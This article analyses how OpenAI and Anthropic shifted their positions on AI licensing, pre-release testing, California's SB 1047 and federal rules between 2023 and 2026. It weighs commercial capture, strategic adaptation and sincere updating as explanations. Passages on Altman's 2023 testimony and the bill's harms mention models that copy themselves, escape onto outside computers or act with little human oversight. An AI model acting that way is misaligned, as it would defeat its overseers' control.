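# How Anthropic, OpenAI and other safety-founded AI companies changed their policy positions, 2023 to 2025

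## The companies, and three explanations for a changed position

OpenAI and Anthropic are American artificial intelligence (AI) developers, best known for the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, respectively. Both began with the claim that advanced AI could do great harm and that people who take that harm seriously should be among those building it. They are safety-founded companies, meaning that their founders gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for starting them. Between 2023 and 2025, both lobbied governments on how to regulate powerful models, whether states or Washington should do it, and the sale of advanced chips to China. Critics have accused both of abandoning their founding purpose for money. Supporting that accusation requires separate evidence that their positions changed and that money was the reason.

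### Who founded them, and why

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledged donations. It was then a non-profit research company, and its founders argued that freedom from "a need to generate financial return" would let it concentrate on human benefit (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote little about danger, conceding in one sentence that it is hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Their remedy was a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

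The wording about safety in OpenAI's founding statement is slightly uncertain. The version on OpenAI's own site reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Two copies from the time of the launch, in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), have "as is possible safely". The missing word makes little difference, but it is a reason to quote founding documents from dated copies. In 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the founding aim more simply than the original had, as "safe artificial general intelligence".

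Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. That May it introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021), led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy, and at least nine colleagues left with them, as AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In an interview reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario said the group left because it believed, more strongly than most people at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not give a model its values. He also put the chance that AI "will go wrong" at perhaps 10% or 20%.

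Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company so worried about AI would still build it. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems. The company admitted that this created a trade-off, since safety-minded research could itself speed up a dangerous technology. If safety work requires staying at the front of the field, commercial success becomes part of the safety plan, and a company will often have both safety and commercial reasons for the same act.

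OpenAI's main voices on policy are Altman, its chief executive, and Kwon, who signed its letter on California's 2024 AI bill. The third is Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House aide who took charge of global affairs in 2024. Anthropic's are Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder. Clark left journalism for OpenAI in 2016 and worked first in communications and then as policy director, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). In March 2026 he became Anthropic's head of public benefit and took over a new internal research institute, which The Decoder covered in *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. That August the company hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino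 Cuellar as first global affairs chief*.

Three other developers either fit the label less well or have little policy record to study. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after years of warning about AI, but he said its purpose was to understand the universe, and its policy record consists largely of his own statements. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, fits the label as well as any company because its founders said that a safe superintelligence would be their only product, but it has almost no public record on legislation. Google DeepMind began in London in 2010 as DeepMind, and some of its founders were already talking about the risks of advanced AI. But Google bought it in 2014, and letters to legislators now generally come from Google, whose interests include search advertising and cloud computing.

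### The terms of the policy argument

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. That limit is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold based on training compute (the number of calculations used to train the model) or cost.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and adding safeguards. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and later that year it published a framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 used the term "safety and security protocol" for such a plan. A company can revise a voluntary framework whenever it likes, but if a statute requires a framework, the state can enforce that requirement.

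Licensing goes further: a developer needs government permission to build or release a powerful model. Permission for each separate release is pre-release approval.

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. One version, a moratorium, bars states from regulating for a set period. Preferring federal rules is a weaker position than asking Congress to stop states from making their own, but the two are easy to confuse because people who hold either position complain about a "patchwork" of state laws.

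Export controls are US government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) abroad, aimed mainly at China. They can also restrict sales of an American developer's own models. Business Standard reported that in 2026 the Trump administration temporarily barred Anthropic from selling its two most capable models to foreigners.

### How to tell whether a position changed

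Two quotations from different years, one supporting regulation and one opposing it, are weak evidence that a company changed its position. To be comparable, they have to address the same question, legal instrument and level of government, with the same conditions attached.

A company can favour federal rules and oppose a state bill without reversing its position. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a federal licensing agency. The following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill that would not have created a licence. In the company's letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, Kwon said that OpenAI supported federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers the bill addressed were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He accepted that states could make rules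 on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

That does not quite clear OpenAI, because none of the federal measures Kwon listed with approval would have made a developer obtain permission before releasing a model. They were an executive order, a bill to give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, and bills on research resources and education. The letter therefore leaves open whether OpenAI still wanted the agency Altman had described, and only a later statement about federal licensing could settle it. Silence is hard to interpret. A company that stops asking for a rule has lowered its priority, which is a real change, but a smaller one than opposing the rule.

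Conditional positions are the hardest to interpret. In the July 2023 Fortune interview, Amodei said he was telling governments not to regulate "what's happening now" but to work out where the technology would be in two years, and to develop the science of measuring what models can do. Someone who holds that view can oppose a detailed rule one year and demand it later, once the measurements exist, without changing his mind. But the condition has to be on record beforehand, because one that first appears in the explanation of the change may be a rationalisation. Amended bills raise a similar problem. A company that opposes a bill one month and supports the amended text the next may have held the same view throughout.

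### The three explanations, and what each predicts

If the comparison shows a change, three explanations are possible. Commercial capture means that revenue, investors and competition moved the company's positions away from its founding purpose. This can happen without anyone lying, since a company can hire and promote people whose honest views happen to suit it. Strategic adaptation means that the company kept its aims but changed its requests to fit what was politically possible. Sincere updating means that its leaders changed their minds because of new evidence or arguments.

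| Evidence | Commercial capture | Strategic adaptation | Sincere updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Changes follow new commercial stakes, or a bill that would bind the company | Changes follow elections and shifts in what can pass | Changes follow test results, incidents or new arguments |
| Reasons given | Objections vary from bill to bill, while the conclusion stays convenient | Leaders describe the same goal and talk about feasibility | Leaders name the evidence and say what they used to think |
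| Private lobbying | Weaker requests in private than in public | Private requests at least as strong as public ones, with compromises on detail | The same view in both places |
| Positions held at a cost | Few, and they give way as the cost rises | The company pays to protect its central aims and trades away the rest | The company bears a cost where the evidence supports the position |
| Changes toward stricter rules | Rare, unless the rules hurt rivals more or look inevitable | They come when politics opens up | They come when evidence of danger grows, even in a hostile political climate |

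Some rows are more useful than others. A company's stated reasons are weak evidence, because a competent policy team can supply good ones for almost any position. A position that loses the company money or government favour is harder to fake. Support for stricter rules seems like the best sign of sincerity, but people have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation.

### Two senses of capture

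That suspicion is of regulatory capture, in which a firm shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Commercial capture, by contrast, changes the firm itself. A company might lose its founding purpose entirely and still fail to persuade any legislators, and a company with sincere motives might persuade a government to adopt rules that happen to protect it.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define capture. Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that industry influence produce a policy outcome against the public interest. Under this definition, lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not influence.

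They also distinguish an older model from a newer one. In the older model, from the economist George Stigler, established firms seek strict rules such as licences to keep competitors out. The newer model also covers firms that lobby for weak rules or none. With both models, almost any lobbying can be criticised, since a company can be accused of shutting out competitors if it asks for licensing and of escaping oversight if it opposes it. The requirement to show a harmful outcome keeps the accusation from being empty.

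Wei and colleagues put the question to 17 sets of AI policy experts in January and February 2024, none of them then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried about rules that were too weak. Only three interviews touched on firms using policy against competitors, and in one of those the expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with "billion-dollar training runs". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also says that technology firms have rarely lobbied for moats in recent decades. This weakens the moat theory somewhat but does not rule it out. Another of the experts reasoned that AI companies did not have such a goal yet because they had still to commercialise their products successfully, and that may have changed since early 2024.

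A larger count, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what it classifies as mechanisms of capture, often alongside the arguments that regulation stifles innovation or that the national interest is at stake. Its definition of "Big AI" includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Kwon's letter on SB 1047 uses both arguments. But counting how often an argument appears cannot establish whether the speaker believes it or whether it is wrong, and the researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs.

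### Why one act can fit all three

In 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding regulation modeled on aviation rules, with mandatory outside testing of the largest models and government power to block a release. In 2025 Anthropic had supported laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei says transparency rules and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible", which is strategic adaptation. He also says recent evidence, above all the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, had made the risks "undeniable", which is sincere updating. Commercial capture is another possible explanation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do so that competitors bear the same expense, and Anthropic already tests its models.

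Amodei's two accounts are not fully consistent. He also writes that premature legislation in 2023 and 2024 could easily have missed the real risks, and that Anthropic had concluded transparency was the right approach for the time. Wanting stronger rules but being unable to get them is different from thinking they would be a mistake. Both may have been true of different people or different proposals. The essay can't settle the question because Amodei wrote it afterwards, but Anthropic's letters and testimony from those years might.

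OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 also fits more than one explanation. Kwon may have been right that expertise on biological and nuclear threats is in Washington. He may have thought a federal law would last longer, and he could point to members of California's congressional delegation who opposed the bill. Or the appeal to federal action may have been an easy way to resist a state bill that was close to passing, when Congress had enacted nothing comparable.

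A single document will rarely distinguish between these explanations, but a series of documents over several years is more likely to. The evidence is weakest on private lobbying, where it would help most. Wei and colleagues write that many firms that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private, but they cite two press reports and do not name the firms.

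## Government licensing of AI models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which two or three reforms they would make. Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass these tests before release. His third proposal was to require audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) is only a rush record of the session, but PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) also describes a proposal for an agency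 to license the most powerful systems.

### What Altman asked for in 2023

Kennedy's question came after an exchange between Altman and Senator Lindsey Graham. Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman said. He also agreed that the agency should be able to revoke a licence, which Graham described as the power to put a company out of business.

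Altman (2023) was more cautious in his prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he wrote that the government "should consider" licensing or registration requirements for models above a threshold of capability, with testing before release and publication of the results. Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, since a registered developer does not have to wait for permission. The firm version of OpenAI's position therefore comes from Altman's answers to senators. The senators did not force him to take that position. Christina Montgomery of IBM, on the same panel, told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, and Altman could have said the same.

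Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence he proposed was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that works at human level in many fields, and not for what models could do in 2023. He said reaching that point "may take a long time". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said that the amount of computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects working below the line would face lighter rules.

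Six days later, in the OpenAI post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the most capable AI projects would eventually need an international body, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They again wanted to exempt projects below a high threshold from licences and audits. Altman had already cited the atomic agency as a precedent at the hearing, while conceding that calling for such a body sounded naive.

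### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he introduced Anthropic as a public benefit corporation that aimed to lead by example, but he told the senators that example would not be enough. His main evidence concerned biological weapons. He said that if models kept improving as he expected, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years they would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. According to the opening statement in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, Anthropic had briefed government officials on this, and all of them found the results disquieting.

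Amodei made three recommendations:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, to keep its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors.
- New and more powerful models should go through a testing and auditing regime.
- The government should fund the science of measuring what AI systems can do, because a testing regime would depend on it.

None of these is a licence, or an agency that could revoke one. However, Fox News reported that Amodei wanted powerful new models kept from the public until they passed the tests. Such a rule amounts to pre-release government approval if the government decides which models have passed, and is weaker if an outside auditor decides. Amodei therefore asked for roughly the second and third of Altman's proposals but not the first. He wanted more than voluntary measures but did not endorse licensing.

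Anthropic's position in 2023 was stricter than the disclosure laws it backed in 2025, and fairly close to the binding rules it called for in 2026. Amodei later claimed that legislating so early could have been a mistake, which seems inconsistent with his asking the Senate for a testing regime in 2023. One possible explanation, based on the third recommendation, is that he wanted mandatory tests in principle but believed that nobody yet knew how to run them. This also fits his remark to Fortune that month about developing the science of measurement first, so he had stated that condition at the time and did not add it later.

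### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

In June 2023 Time published Billy Perrigo's investigation *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, based on documents he had obtained from the European Commission about the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. The act places its heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In a paper it gave officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Some of the changes OpenAI suggested later appeared in the draft law.

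The report did considerable damage to Altman's reputation as an advocate of regulation, but OpenAI's paper and his Senate testimony contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the hearing, about a model far weaker than those Altman wanted the government to license. Altman also told Hirono publicly that current models did not need a licence. It is consistent to oppose heavy regulation of GPT-3 but support it for a system near AGI.

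Still, the two episodes together fit what commercial capture would predict. OpenAI resisted a rule that would soon apply to its existing products but asked for a strict rule on products it had not yet built. Altman's request put little burden on the company when he made it. His sincerity could be tested only when those future systems, or a serious proposal to control them, came closer.

### "Disastrous": the hearing of May 2025

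Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The hearing was about winning the AI race against China. Donald Trump was president again and had made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI, including Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman did not ask for licensing, an agency or required tests. He wrote that AGI would not reach its potential unless it was safe, and that OpenAI searched its own models for flaws "relentlessly". Most of the statement was about the benefits of AI and the chips, energy and data centres it would need. He promoted Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that OpenAI had announced that January with Oracle and SoftBank.

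*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) gives the whole exchange in which Altman used the word "disastrous". Cruz first attacked California's SB 1047 as a kind of motor vehicle department for registering AI models. He then asked how harmful it would be to the AI race if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said he thought that would be disastrous. He spent the rest of his answer on limits on training data, the difficulty of building infrastructure, and his worry that governments would set standards too early, and did not discuss approval further. He was content for a public body to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

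In the introduction to the transcript, Lima-Strong wrote that Altman had used the word about proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems" before release. Cruz had asked more narrowly about government approval, and a law can require companies to vet their models without requiring the government to approve the result. Later in the hearing, Senator John Hickenlooper asked about independent evaluations, which he specified would be voluntary, and Altman called them a very important part of OpenAI's process. It is unclear from that answer whether Altman would have accepted a legal duty to test.

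Altman did accept some regulation. He told Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that self-regulation was not sufficient and that "some policy is good". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that one light-touch federal framework would be fine, but that fifty sets of state rules would be quite bad. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption of state laws. Asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards, the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president. But Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

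### Did he reverse himself?

A reasonable defence of Altman is that his two testimonies were about different policies. Cruz asked a loaded question, in which he described the approval process as heavy-handed, compared it to European rules, and mentioned no threshold that would limit it to the most dangerous models. Someone who wanted a licence for a few extremely capable systems could still think that a general approval process would be a disaster.

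The defence would be more convincing if Altman had made the distinction himself in 2025, as he had to Ossoff in 2023. Schatz gave him an opening by saying that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval and asking what else was needed. Altman replied that people want products that are generally safe, and that nobody boarding an aeroplane expects to do the safety testing personally. The comparison was odd for an opponent of prior approval, since passengers can take an aeroplane's safety for granted partly because a government agency certified the design before airlines could use it.

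Altman's position is even harder to defend as consistent given the conditions he set in 2023. He had said that licensing was for systems approaching AGI, which might be a long way off. His 2025 statement didn't mention a licensing agency, though he wrote in it that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his own estimate, the systems he had wanted to license were less than four years away. Someone who still held the 2023 view should have been asking for the agency more urgently, since Congress is slow and an agency takes years to set up.

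Altman changed his position on government permission. Both testimonies concerned federal law, and the agency he first proposed would have run something very like the prior approval he later rejected. He still accepted some federal rules and praised outside testing, so it is less accurate to say that he turned against regulation altogether.

### Explanations for the change

Altman's own explanation, which he gave to Schatz, was that policy could easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works". To his credit, he acknowledged that his view had changed, but he did not say what he had learned. The nearest he came to evidence was telling Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI often had to launch new features without offering them in the European Union, because of the long process there before a model could be released. This disadvantages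 European users and is a fair argument against requiring approval. But it also disadvantages OpenAI, and it does not address the dangers that had led him to ask for licensing.

The change of administration, an obvious alternative explanation, seems to account for only part of OpenAI's shift on licensing. A request for a licensing agency had almost no chance in a Republican Senate whose Commerce chairman regarded even voluntary guidance as disguised regulation. That can explain why Altman stopped asking, but not as easily why he attacked the idea, since a company waiting for better political conditions would want to keep its old request respectable. The dates also fit poorly, because Biden was still president when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and the federal measures it praised in its letter already included no licence.

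Commercial interest fits the timing, but so much changed in those two years that almost any explanation would fit. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users by the 2025 hearing, and delaying a release had become much more expensive. Altman was fairly open about his commercial interest. While arguing that American companies had to win at the product level, he told Schmitt that he was "talking my book a little bit", a phrase investors use when their advice favours their own holdings.

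Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, offered a version of the commercial explanation before Altman changed his position. He reminded the senators that OpenAI had promised to work free of the need for financial return, and said that it was now largely beholden to Microsoft, its biggest investor. Altman said in his written testimony that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control the company. Even if Marcus was right, dependence on an investor can't be the whole reason Altman later opposed a licensing agency, because OpenAI was already beholden to Microsoft when he asked for one. A better version of the commercial explanation is that licensing became a more immediate constraint on OpenAI's business. In 2023 a licence would have applied to distant systems, but by 2025, with AGI expected within a few years, it might have applied to the company's next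 few products.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

The following year, the government itself became interested in examining models before release. Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily hand over their models for up to 30 days of testing before a full launch. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman went to Washington in June 2026 and asked Congress for more money for the Department of Commerce's testing programme, including for scientists who specialise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked Congress to reject any requirement that companies get federal approval before releasing a model.

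The report relies on unnamed people familiar with Altman's message, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript. If it is accurate, it largely settles the doubt about 2025, because this time the question did not include the words "heavy-handed" and he was arguing against approval itself. It also counts against strategic adaptation. A Republican president had made testing before release respectable, so if Altman had been holding back his 2023 request until the politics improved, he could have revived at least part of it. Instead, he argued for keeping approval out of the law.

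There is a case for what he asked, because a government needs expert staff before it can run an approval system well. Without them, it would approve dangerous models and delay harmless ones. Amodei had made a similar point in 2023 when he asked for funding for measurement. But Altman's 2023 proposal also barred the release of models that failed their tests. Without that rule, a company could release a model even after testers found a serious danger. The licence was meant to keep safety from depending on the company's willingness to act on the findings.

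OpenAI changed its position again on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is closer to its 2023 position than a request for voluntary testing, but mandatory regulation doesn't necessarily give the government any say over releases. Congress could require every developer to test its models, publish the results and hire an auditor, and still let the company decide whether to release them. Altman's original proposal went further because it let the agency withhold or withdraw permission.

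Three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The external auditor resembles the third of Altman's 2023 proposals, but his auditors were to check models against standards set by law, and the agency could act on what they found. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of which binding rules it would accept, since Anthropic also signed while asking for much stricter ones.

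## California's SB 1047, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive AI models plan for catastrophes and answer to the state for their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer talk about regulation only in general terms, because the bill might bind them within two years. Legislators had amended it eight times by early July and rewrote much of it in August, so a claim that a company supported or opposed SB 1047 is unclear without a date.

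### The bill before the August amendments

The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analysed the bill in June, estimated that 10^26 calculations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill would therefore have applied only to future models. It allowed a state office to change the calculation threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

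The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

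Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and name the tests that would establish this. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as not meaning full or practical certainty. Developers also had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor annually. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

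A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive these filings, publish guidance and advise the state's Attorney General on violations. Developers only had to "consider" the guidance, but the Attorney General could sue any developer that broke the bill's rules. From 2026, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The state did not have to show that anyone had suffered harm, and Anthropic objected to this pre-harm enforcement more than to anything else in the bill. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only after actual harm or when there was an imminent risk to public safety.

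The Assembly committee insisted that none of this amounted to a licensing regime. That was fair, because the developer would decide when to release a model and the state would have to go to court to block a release. The text the committee proposed in June came closer to licensing, since from 2028 it would have required a certificate from an accredited private auditor before each release. Legislators replaced the certificate with an annual audit on 3 July, almost three weeks before Anthropic wrote its letter.

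### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill in its current form but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. It agreed with much of Wiener's case, saying that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that its own Responsible Scaling Policy had been a reasonable burden through two product launches. It wanted the law to require every developer above the $100 million threshold to adopt a similar plan and be honest about it.

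Anthropic mainly objected to letting the state judge the quality of a safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and they still found many ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product. A new state office that had never built a frontier model might do worse, and its mistakes would have the force of law. Anthropic called safety plans "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into bad practices.

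Anthropic proposed the deterrence model instead. Developers would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist used the laptop to plan, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But developers can train an AI model to refuse, and Anthropic argued that this gives them a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

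Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could still act before any harm occurred by penalising a company that failed to write, publish or follow a plan, or that made materially false statements about it. The state could also intervene when there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this left so little to enforce in advance, Anthropic wanted the Frontier Model Division abolished.

Anthropic's request on whistleblowers is harder to defend. The bill protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic thought this could invite spurious complaints and leaks of trade secrets. It wanted the new protection to exclude contractors and cover only reports about false statements or failures to follow the company's plan. But if the state does not inspect safety plans,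 it relies more on insiders to learn that one is dangerously weak. Anthropic's version would have given an employee who reported such a weakness no new protection, although existing labour law would still have applied.

Anthropic committed to supporting the bill if the legislature made every change on the list, but said it "may or may not" support a version with only some of them.

### The August amendments

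Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, as the bill left Wicks's committee. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text the Legislature finally passed.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| No penalties before harm, apart from a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Main penalties on developers only if a violation causes harm or an imminent risk to public safety, but injunctions with no such condition |
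| A plan's quality should count in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Adopted, as "relevant but not conclusive" |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let an existing agency raise the threshold for covered models | Abolished, but the existing agency can move the threshold either way, issues guidance and writes binding rules for auditors |
| Publish a redacted plan | Adopted, and extended to audit reports |
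| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed |
| Remove uniform pricing for AI models and cloud computing | Removed |
| Remove checks on large customers by cloud providers | Kept |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Broad protection kept, including for contractors, with simpler duties for contracting firms |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours kept |
| Remove the open-ended clause on other grave harms | Kept |

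The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Calvin described it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, concluded that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that some people thought Wiener had weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

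The final text was stricter than the July version in a few places. Annual audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish their safety plans, which the July version required them to file with the Division. The final text kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but narrowed its wording slightly.

### One weak safety plan under three versions of the law

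Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model in 2026. The developer publishes a safety plan, describes it honestly and follows it, but the plan includes no serious test of whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

Under the July bill, the Attorney General could sue before any harm occurred, arguing that the developer's plan gave no reasonable assurance of safety. The penalty could reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court could order a shutdown only if it found an imminent risk. If criminals used the model's instructions to attack the grid and caused $600 million of damage, the state could seek the same penalty plus monetary and punitive damages, and a court could order the developer to change the model, shut it down or delete it.

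Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could do nothing about the plan before the attack unless catastrophe was imminent, because the developer had written a plan, followed it and not lied. After the attack, the missing test would count as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care, and the developer could share liability with the criminals. This rule would apply only if the damage exceeded $500 million. If the attack had cost $400 million, ordinary negligence law would have applied.

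Under the final bill, the state could not collect the percentage penalty before the attack unless there was an imminent risk, but the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, perhaps one requiring the missing test. The July text had allowed injunctions only after harm or when a risk was imminent, and the final text dropped that condition. Calvin explained the change by saying that California law already limits injunctions to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The annual auditor might also have noticed the gap and reported it. After the attack, the state could recover damages and a penalty of up to $20 million, about 3% of the loss.

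Under the July version of the bill, the state could fine a developer before any harm occurred but could not get an injunction. The amendments removed pre-harm fines and allowed pre-harm injunctions instead. A developer with a weak plan would have had less to fear from a fine but could have faced a court order earlier.

A large AI company could probably survive the loss in this example, but deterrence works less well for larger losses. If a model helped to cause a pandemic costing hundreds of billions of dollars, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Compensation is also a poor remedy for mass death. The Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

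Anthropic would reply that early penalties help only if the state can recognise a bad plan. That is a reasonable doubt about a new office judging a new science, but a plan with no test for an obvious danger is easy to recognise as bad, and a court could penalise it without deciding which test would be best. Anthropic's exception for imminent danger would help only if somebody discovered the danger in time, which is another reason to protect the employees most likely to notice it.

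### Amodei's letter to Newsom

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Gavin Newsom, California's governor, about the amended bill. The letter described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

In his letter, Amodei set out the bill's advantages and disadvantages to help Newsom decide, and advised him on carrying out the law if he signed it. Many headlines reported the letter as an endorsement, although Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill or said that Anthropic supported it. He praised the bill for making companies adopt safety plans and tell the truth about them, and for linking liability to the quality of a plan. He worried that the new rules for auditors might indirectly bring back prescriptive standards, and that the Attorney General could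 seek injunctions before any harm occurred. He described that power as one the Attorney General "retains", although the July text hadn't included it. He still disliked the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules, but considered the burden manageable if officials were sensible.

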